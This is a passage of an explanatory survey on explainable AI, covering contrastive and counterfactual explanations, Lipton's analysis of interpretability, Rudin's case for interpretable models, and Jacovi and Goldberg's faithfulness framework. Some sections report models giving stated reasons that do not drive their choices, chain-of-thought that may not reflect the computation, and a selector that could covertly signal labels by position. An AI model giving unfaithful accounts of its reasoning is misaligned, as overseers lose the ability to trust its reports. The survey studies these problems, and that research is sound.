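Some evidence suggests that people benefit from contrastive explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns software agents that act on explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations of their behaviour were significantly shorter than full ones, and their median length didn't increase as the full explanations got longer. They were also associated with more trust and better self-rated understanding of the system. The study warns that the foil has to match what the user expected, and suggests letting users state it themselves.

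### Nearest counterfactuals and differences

Machine learning researchers more often give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017. As Miller describes their argument, these explanations tell people enough to understand and contest a decision without anyone having to inspect the model's internals. A common choice is the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change that is enough to change the output. Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions find a counterfactual without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. Using that difference can lead to a different answer.

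Suppose a bank uses a very simple model with three features. Income and debt are in thousands, and the model computes

score = income − 2 × debt − 5 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 10. Three people apply:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40 | 15 | 2 | 0 | Refuse |
| Tom | 40 | 5 | 2 | 20 | Approve |
| Inga | 40 | 15 | 0 | 10 | Approve |

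The model refused Ruth rather than Tom because of her debt, the only entry on which they differ. If we give Ruth Tom's debt and run the model again, her score rises to 20 and the model approves her. It refused Ruth rather than Inga because of the missed payments. Debt can't explain this second contrast, because Inga owes just as much. Both explanations are correct, but each answers only its own question. On Gijsbers's view these are contrasts of parallels, but we can also put them as questions about Ruth alone. We then ask why the model refused her rather than approving her, while holding fixed whatever she shares with Tom, or with Inga.

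To find Ruth's nearest counterfactual, we need a way to compare a change in income with a change in debt. Suppose we divide each change by the typical difference between applicants, which is 20 for income, 5 for debt and 1 for missed payments, and add up the results to get a distance. Ruth needs ten more points. She could get them with 10 more income (10/20 = 0.5), 5 less debt (5/5 = 1) or 2 fewer missed payments (2/1 = 2). No combination of these changes gives a smaller distance than raising income alone, so the nearest counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved her if her income had been 50.

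That is true, and it answers one of the what-if questions that matter on Woodward's account. But income explains neither contrast, since all three applicants earn 40. If Ruth had asked why she was refused when Tom wasn't, this answer would wrongly suggest that Tom earns more.

Each method depends on a choice. If the typical difference in debt were 20 instead of 5, reducing Ruth's debt would have a distance of only 0.25, and the nearest counterfactual would involve her debt instead of her income. The difference explanations wouldn't change, but they depend on whom we compare her with. A fourth applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 15 and no missed payments would differ from Ruth in two ways, either of which would have been enough to get her approved. The difference model gives us no way to choose which to mention, which is the question Peter Lipton raised about multiple differences. The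 model also doesn't help much if Ruth asks only why she was refused rather than approved, because with no second applicant to hold anything fixed, Miller's conditions allow an answer in terms of any of the three entries.

### Contrastive explanations of language models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use these scores to ask why a model wrote a wrong token rather than a right one. They start from

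Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

and work backwards through the network, dividing this difference among the values that produced it until each input token has a share. A positive share favours the wrong token and a negative share favours the right one. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever has nothing to do with the choice between them.

One example prompt asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative share, so it did nothing to favour "and", whereas it clearly did favour "and" in a model with 4 billion weights.

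The method needs a suitable foil, and most failures didn't have one. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token with the right one would lead the model back to a correct answer, and that the two tokens' logits differ by more than 1. About 200 of 926 failures qualified, and the share ranged from 17.0 per cent on long tasks for software agents to 40.7 per cent on mathematics problems. On the agent, coding and instruction-following tasks, the input shares revealed a pattern in most qualifying cases. Across all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was too little weight on the relevant tokens.

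Many of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced the shares through the network's layers. After writing that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, one model continued with a 0 instead of a 1, and the shares didn't show why. The researchers identified these patterns by inspection, already knowing which token was right. Somewhat reassuringly, masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to turn a model away from its error. The researchers studied only models with fewer than 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

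A language model can also produce a contrastive explanation itself. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models answer questions by choosing among short profiles, then asked which option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model said it had ruled out a film because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

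The results are mixed. With three models and four options, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, the sentence stating the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. That result didn't hold with three other models, or with six options. Rastogi designed the study to compare the effect of these sentences with their effect when added to an option that the model hadn't mentioned, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The strongest effect, which was unrelated to the stated reason, appeared with six options. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option that the model had named than when he added it to one that the model hadn't mentioned.

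## Interpretability: Zachary Lipton's analysis of the word

Machine learning papers often recommend a model as "interpretable" without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) reviews the literature and concludes that the word has no settled meaning, not even an unwritten one, and that claims using it only look scientific. Researchers want interpretability for various and sometimes conflicting reasons, and apply the word to different properties of models.

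Lipton was responding to the common claim that linear models are preferable to deep neural networks because people can interpret them. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the bank's formula did for Ruth. A deep network has many layers of units. The paper considers only supervised learning, in which training fits a model to examples that come with the right answers.

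### What people want from an interpretable model

Researchers need only a supervised model's outputs and the right answers to score it, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that the score leaves out. Zachary Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when the training objective differs from their real aim. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to find productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a quantity for training to maximise.

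This is good advice, since people should say what is missing before they choose a method. As a diagnosis, though, it is rather hard to refute. A biologist might be curious about how a model predicts protein shapes even if the predictions were all she needed for her work. We could say that her real aim includes satisfying that curiosity, but then any wish that predictions don't satisfy counts as a mismatch.

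"The Mythos of Model Interpretability" separates five aims of interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. If trusting a model means being confident that it is usually right, a good test record is enough without an interpretation. But trust can also mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a doctor misreads 10 scans in 100 and a model misreads 5. If the doctor also misreads those 5, the hospital loses no accuracy by relying on the model. If she would have read them correctly, it is still worth having her check.

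Researchers also study models hoping to find causes. A simple model may reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but a model trained to predict will use any association that improves its predictions, including one that comes from an unobserved common cause. Interpreting the model can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test.

Transferability concerns whether a model will still work when conditions change. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and it gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This matched the records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 patients with asthma died, compared with 10 in 100 other patients, but that 20 in 100 of the asthma patients would have died without the extra treatment.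 The model's estimate of 5 per cent for asthma patients would be correct, and a test on more records from the same hospitals would confirm it. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, the asthma patients would lose the extra treatment, and their risk would rise to 20 per cent.

People sometimes change the conditions on purpose. A credit score depends partly on how much of the available credit a person uses. Someone who owes 2,000 against a limit of 4,000 can halve that ratio by getting the limit raised to 8,000, even though they are no better able to repay.

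A model can also be meant to inform a person who makes the decision. Lipton compares this to a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If he just names a conference, she can't combine what he knows with what she knows. A diagnostic model that points to similar past cases can help a doctor without revealing how it works.

Lastly, people want to check that decisions are fair and ethical. A model that predicts who will reoffend may be accurate and still discriminate by race. Zachary Lipton argues that people can contest a decision only if its explanation makes claims that could turn out to be false, and there is a way to change the decision if they do. He found little published work on interpretability that dealt with this.

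An explanation that serves one of these aims can work against another. If the pneumonia model's output had come with examples of similar patients, the doctor would have seen people with asthma who recovered. Those examples would have been informative, but they would also have made her more confident in using the model for the purpose it was unfit for.

### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency means being able to see how a model works. Zachary Lipton distinguishes three kinds, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

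A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The bank's three-feature formula easily meets this standard. "Reasonable" is vague, but this matters little because human patience is limited. A large model can still require little work for each output. A full tree of yes-or-no questions, 20 levels deep, has over a million end points, but each applicant has to answer only 20 questions. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, because a linear model with thousands of inputs or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

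A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might mean "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", for example. This requires inputs that mean something by themselves, and even then the weights are easy to misread. Zachary Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include things like old age. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

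| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both younger and older people, but older people are more likely to get vaccinated and to catch flu. A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points, which makes the vaccine look harmful. If we add old age as an input, the best-fitting weight on vaccination becomes −6 points. Each weight correctly describes its own model, but it would be a mistake to read either one as the effect of the vaccine without knowing the model's other inputs.

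*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on new data, provided that the inputs don't duplicate one another. Nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is useful if a bank retrains its model every night without human supervision, but it wouldn't help Ruth find out why the model refused her. Lipton adds that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

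### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

If we call people interpretable at all, it is because they can give an account of their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the account may be separate from the one that produced the decision. The paper describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation for models:

- Text explanations can come from a second model. Krening and colleagues, for instance, had one model choose actions in a game and trained another to describe the strategy in the way human players had described theirs.
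- Visualisations show what a network has learned. When researchers altered images so as to excite certain units more strongly, dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the network had trained on so many pictures of animals.
- Local explanations describe what the output depends on near one particular input. A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. Another method fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around that input.
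- Explanations by example present the cases that the network represents as most similar to the one in question.

These methods don't require anyone to give up an accurate model, but it is hard to know when their explanations are right. Krening and colleagues' second model learned to match what human players had said, so its text could be convincing whatever the first model was doing. A saliency map can change greatly when a single pixel changes. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that research on text and visual explanations had focused on their form and appeal, and still lacked a standard of correctness.

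Zachary Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially if developers optimise them to satisfy the people who ask for them. He gives the example of college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership", and these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination. His warning is a good reason to check whether each explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, a property researchers now call faithfulness, but it doesn't show that most post-hoc explanations fail the check.

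### Are linear models more interpretable?

Zachary Lipton argues that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks, because the comparison depends on which sense of "interpretable" is meant. Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. They lose simulatability when they have too many inputs, and decomposability when engineers have processed the inputs so heavily that they no longer mean much to anyone. Networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs. In work on medical records, Lipton and two colleagues found that linear models could approach a network's performance only with heavily engineered inputs.

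Lipton's argument refutes the blanket claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. His point about decomposability is weaker, because his definition covers weights and calculations as well as inputs. A deep network that takes raw blood-pressure measurements has meaningful inputs, but thousands of its internal values may have no intuitive explanation. It would be fairer to say that both models fail the test, in different places. The argument also doesn't establish anything about typical cases. Some linear models are harder to follow than some networks, but a bank choosing between a ten-input formula and a network with a million weights can still expect to understand the formula better.

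### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Zachary Lipton also warns that transparency can conflict with the broader aims of AI. Developers might win doctors' trust with a simpler model but make care worse in the long run. He wants anyone who gives up predictive power for transparency to be sure they aren't just giving in to an institution's prejudice against new methods.

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for the other side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. She finds that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous offences. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York, the methods she compared differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team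 gained much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes over 130 factors. Her alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of both kinds of error. A computer found the three rules by minimising

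share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* sets the price of complexity. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one.

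As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against paying for a secret tool when a free and open one performs as well, but it doesn't test whether three rules can match a deep network.

Rudin also argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be identical to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and its readers can't tell when. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the model may calculate its answers differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, with race as an input, and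 concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

This is a serious problem for surrogate models. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "The bank's model would have approved Ruth if her debt had been 5" is true, and far shorter than most models. Rudin objects that such partial accounts often omit what matters. In one of her examples, the saliency map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks much the same as the map for why it might show a flute. The map shows which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

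She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She also says some high-stakes uses might need a fully opaque model, though she had never come across such a case.

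Rudin and Zachary Lipton don't contradict each other, since Lipton says that transparency *can* conflict with performance and Rudin denies that it must. Gambhir and colleagues help show when it will by describing a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. A narrower range reduces accuracy only if the pattern in the data falls outside it. Three rules may capture most of what anyone can predict about rearrest, but no short list of rules captures the structure of English. Gambhir and colleagues suggest that the best choice in science is often the most interpretable model that is expressive enough for the job.

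Another response is to put accuracy first. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this position as holding medical models to the same standards of evidence as other treatments, which would make some opacity acceptable. Doctors do prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. The pneumonia model shows that a test on old records would not be enough evidence, because the model would have passed it. A trial in which the model decided who got treated could have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk. Anyone who could see how the model used asthma might have spotted the fault without that risk.

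### Later attempts to fix the concept

Lipton's advice that every claim of interpretability should specify which sense of the word is meant is the part of his paper that has held up best. Four years later, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) still found no consensus on the definition, and reported that most earlier work had treated interpretability as something "you will know ... when you see it". The survey defines it as the ability to provide explanations in terms that people understand, and uses "explainability" as a synonym.

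Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, distinguish explanation from interpretation. They argue that neural networks, however complex, are already explainable by the ordinary standards of philosophy of science. For a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms, a Hempel-style explanation of one classification would list all the weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule for choosing the most probable class. The amount of detail makes this harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. Interpretation, on their account, is the process of turning an explanation into a more understandable one. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is therefore a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

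The drawback is that "explainable" then means very little. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a deduction with an irrelevant fact added is still an explanation, though it may be a much worse one. By that standard, Ruth would have an explanation as soon as the bank sent her its model's weights. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call the distinction "rather stipulative". They point out that computer scientists usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to make clearer.

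Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat interpretability and explainability as one thing and define both through understanding. They mean understanding a whole subject, which involves more than knowing why a particular fact holds. This leads to a dilemma, because a complete explanation of a deep network is too complicated to use and a simplified one is partly false. They suggest that we might require truth of explanations but not of understanding, so a simplified model could still give some understanding to people who know where it is wrong. They admit that this won't satisfy philosophers such as Khalifa, who think that understanding something largely means knowing a correct explanation of it.

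Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, define interpretability as understanding a model's structure, and explainability as connecting that structure to what scientists know about the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had another value. Some formulas for how matter is distributed in clumps of dark matter are interpretable but not explained, since physicists know what each parameter does to the curve but not why the curve has that shape. The distinction also fits the pneumonia model, where interpretation shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but explaining this as a result of the treatment takes knowledge of hospitals.

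| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Having a form that someone has restricted to make the model useful or to respect known facts about the subject | Having a second model that imitates an opaque one |
| *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* | The ability to give explanations in understandable terms | The same |
| Erasmus and colleagues | The possibility of turning an explanation into a more understandable one | Having an explanation, understandable or not |
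| Beisbart and Räz | The degree to which people understand a model | The same |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding a model's structure | Connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject |

Erasmus and colleagues put explanation first and interpretation second, while Gambhir and colleagues reverse the order. A developer who promises an "explainable" model could therefore be promising almost nothing under one definition and a scientific achievement under another. Arguing about the words seems unlikely to settle which definition is correct, and it is probably enough for people to say which one they mean.

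### What still holds for language models

Most of what Zachary Lipton wrote about deep networks in 2016 applies to current language models, often more strongly. They are not simulatable. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each weight, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 19 years to produce a single token with a small model of 0.6 billion weights. Gambhir and colleagues class networks of this kind as "barely interpretable".

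A language model's inputs are fairly meaningful, since most tokens are words or recognisable parts of words, but its internal values are not. Researchers know exactly what each part computes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, but that falls short of the intuitive explanation that decomposability requires. Researchers have since tried to supply one with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Lipton didn't foresee this progress in his 2016 paper, though someone still has to interpret each feature.

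Algorithmic transparency has improved a little. Gambhir and colleagues describe evidence that training tends to favour smooth or simple solutions, which helps explain why large networks work on new data. They add that this depends on the data and isn't guaranteed, so the 2016 claim that nobody can promise success on a new problem still holds.

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying the right answers. Zachary Lipton seems right to have expected that such a change wouldn't remove the need for interpretation. He reasoned that the reward must still be a well-defined number, and nobody can write fairness as one.

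Lipton's warning about text explanations matters more now that a language model can write out its own steps before it answers. In 2016 a separate model had to write the text. Gambhir and colleagues say that this chain of thought can help people notice errors and intervene, but that it may not reflect the underlying computation.

The 2018 version says that predictive models "are not capable of reasoning at all", and gives the example of an image classifier that labels every orange object a basketball because all the orange objects in its training data were basketballs. The claim was reasonable for such classifiers, but it is much too sweeping for newer models that break a problem into steps and check their own work, even if people disagree about whether to call this reasoning.

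The paper also assumes that anyone who wants to understand a model can look inside it. Many language models belong to companies that don't release the weights, so users of these models would have none of the three kinds of transparency even if the models were simple.

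## Faithfulness and plausibility: Jacovi and Goldberg's framework

The college admissions officials in Zachary Lipton's example gave accounts that sounded convincing but often didn't describe how they had chosen. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

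An explanation can have either property without the other. Krening and colleagues' text explanations, which a second model learned from what human players had said, could be plausible without being faithful. A full record of a network's multiplications would be perfectly faithful, but few people would find it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites four previous offences, but the prediction actually depended on the defendant's postcode. The explanation gives the judge unjustified confidence, and the defence will spend its time disputing the offences. With no explanation, she would have known that she didn't know the grounds for the prediction, and an unconvincing one would have made her cautious. Jacovi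 and Goldberg conclude that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

### Five guidelines

They offer five guidelines for evaluating faithfulness:

1. Say whether you are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and choose a suitable method.
2. Don't rely on people's judgements of how good an explanation is.
3. Don't rely on answers that people have marked as correct.
4. Don't take anyone's word that a model is "inherently interpretable".
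5. Don't treat better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness.

The argument for the second guideline is that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. This is right for opaque models, but anyone can check an explanation of the bank's three-entry formula against the formula itself. The guideline also allows asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation, a test that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss.

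The pneumonia model shows why the third guideline matters. Doctors asked to mark the correct reasons for a patient's risk would never say that asthma lowers it. An explanation that cited asthma as lowering the model's estimate would score badly against their answers, even though it would be true and very useful for understanding the model. The fourth guideline applies to claims like Rudin's that some models provide faithful explanations by design. Jacovi and Goldberg want such explanations to pass the same tests as post-hoc ones.

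To support the fifth guideline, they imagine a system whose heat map colours each word of a text by its supposed importance to the output. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who always accepts its answers gets 80 right. With the heat map, she notices that highlighted commas look like a poor basis for an answer, works out those 20 questions herself and gets, say, 10 right, for a total of 90.

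The heat map has helped her only by warning her when the model may be wrong. It is entirely wrong about which words mattered. No real system would be this extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance in the same way. Faithful explanations might also help users, so better performance doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful.

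### Three assumptions behind the tests

To compare an explanation with a model's "reasoning process", we have to decide when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition in the literature, but they argue that existing tests rest on three assumptions. They leave it to later work to determine whether the assumptions are true, and say of the last that they "do not necessarily endorse it".

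The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One corollary is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Another is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to decisions that differ from the model's.

Two sorting algorithms provide a counterexample. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both produce the same output for every list. A method that described both programs correctly would explain them differently, so it would be unfaithful by the first corollary. Defining "reasoning" as only how outputs depend on inputs would avoid this result, because that is the same for both programs. But faithfulness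 would then have nothing to do with a model's internal steps, which are often what people want to know about.

The second corollary still holds, because it depends only on the more obvious half of the assumption, that the same process gives the same outputs. If a surrogate approves an applicant whom the bank's model refuses, it can't be using the same process as the model. But matching outputs don't show that the processes are the same.

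The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. But suppose a bank's program refuses anyone with three or more missed payments, and otherwise refuses anyone whose debt is more than half their income. Two applicants each have an income of 30 and a debt of 16, but one has missed three payments and the other two. The program refuses the first without using her debt and the second because of it. Correct explanations of these two refusals must differ.

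The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Its corollary is that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Researchers who rely on this assumption may test a heat map by deleting the words it marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either is enough for the model to label it negative. Deleting only one leaves the label unchanged, which makes each word seem unimportant, but deleting both would change the label, so the two words don't contribute independently.

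The tests still have some use despite these counterexamples, because many models respond smoothly to small changes and many words contribute more or less separately. But an explanation may fail a test because the test's assumption doesn't hold in that case.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about faithfulness concerns attention, a part of many networks that process text. The networks in this argument turn each word into a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Attention gives each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network computes its output from the weighted average. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and took the map to show which words were responsible for the output.

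In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if this were right, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text in order, so each word's hidden state can carry information about other words. On film reviews, they ranked the words by attention and by how sensitive the output was to each one. The average correlation between the rankings was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a much simpler network, in which each hidden state depends on only one word, it was about 0.65.

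They then changed the weights by hand. In one negative review, the network's attention had emphasised the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the output at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each hidden state carries so much information about the whole review that any one of them, used alone, would produce a score of −4.6. Then every weighted average is also −4.6, which the network converts to

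1 / (1 + *e*^4.6) ≈ 0.01

and the weights make no difference at all. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing themselves. They also found an exception. When a network detected diabetes from hospital records, apparently by relying on a few decisive words, changing the weights did change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each review, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Second, attention only has to provide *an* explanation, not the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the network reduces them to a single number, so we should expect many different weightings to give the same result.

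In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that replacing the learned weights with equal ones hardly affected performance on two sets of news texts, so those tasks could not help settle the question. For the other tasks, they trained a complete second model to match the original's outputs while using attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, it classified as well as the original (0.905 against 0.902 on a common accuracy measure) with very different weights. A real model can therefore produce rival weights, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how freely the weights could vary.

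In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processes each word in isolation, and they fixed how much weight it gave each word. On film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival weights. This is good evidence that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because words can be useful to a simple model without being what the original network relied on.

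Jacovi and Goldberg say that Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, since they looked for different explanations of nearly the same decision on the same input. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, since they compared two models with matching outputs. But like the sorting programs, two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, and a faithful explanation should then give them different weights. The result counts against attention only if the two models work in the same way, which nobody had shown.

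Neither side clearly won. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) also changed the attention weights of trained models, and found that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is far from a fail-safe guide. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the dispute prompted several modified forms of attention meant to give better explanations, while Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needed attention to explain models when other measures of importance already existed. Researchers still use attention as an explanation, and sometimes check it. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention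 gives *an* explanation, and tests its model by removing the sentences with the highest attention scores.

### Does leaving something out make an explanation false?

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers keep finding counterexamples to one explanation method after another, and expect this to continue. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), the explanation will differ from the reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

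The pigeonhole principle shows less than this. If there are more possible reasoning processes than possible explanations, two different processes must share an explanation, but that explanation can be true of both. "The model would have approved her if her debt had been 5" may be true of two applicants whose forms differ in every other way. The argument is stronger for surrogates, which give an output for every input. If two models disagree about some applicant and share a surrogate, the surrogate must mispredict at least one model's output for that applicant.

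The reply to Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models must be wrong therefore applies here too. Leaving something out doesn't by itself make a description false. A street map that shows no trees isn't wrong about trees, but it is misleading if it is titled "Everything in the Park" or if readers have good reason to think it shows everything. Whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is presented as covering, which is unclear for many explanations.

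Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that highlighting a word can be read in two ways. Highlighting "awful" in a review that also contains "terrible" might mean that "awful" is enough for the negative label, which is true, or that the label depends on "awful", which is false because "terrible" would produce it anyway. American lenders face a stricter standard. When they refuse someone credit, they must state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules they may not leave any of them out, so a notice can be inaccurate because it omits one.

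The counterexamples directly support Jacovi and Goldberg's pessimism about existing methods, so it doesn't depend on the pigeonhole argument. That argument doesn't show that every short explanation must be unfaithful.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, rather than simply whether it is faithful. They suggest that researchers could measure a method's faithfulness for a particular model and task, since its explanations might be faithful when a model judges film reviews but not when it answers questions. Researchers could also measure faithfulness for particular regions of the input space, such as a group of similar cases or a single case.

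Jain and Wallace's results fit both suggestions. Attention weights agreed much better with other measures of importance in the simple network than in the recurrent ones. In the diabetes task, the output depended on these weights when the model detected the disease, but much less when it didn't.

The judge needs the second kind of measurement. If she knows only that a method is faithful for 95 per cent of defendants, she can't tell whether this defendant is among the other 5 per cent. A single figure can also be ambiguous. "Ninety per cent faithful" might mean that nine explanations in ten are entirely right, or that 90 per cent of the claims in each explanation are right. Jacovi and Goldberg left defining a measure as a challenge to other researchers.

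### How people read highlights as reasons

Later that year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness itself "vague and incomplete". They studied models in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor produces the output from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the highlighted words were provably the predictor's only input.

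Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways such highlights can mislead. The selector might work out the label itself and signal it by position, for example by highlighting words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor could then ignore what the words mean. To test whether this was possible, they trained another network to guess a model's output from the positions alone. For one model, it guessed correctly on 69 per cent of film reviews, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They acknowledge that this shows the positions carried the information but doesn't show that the predictor used it.

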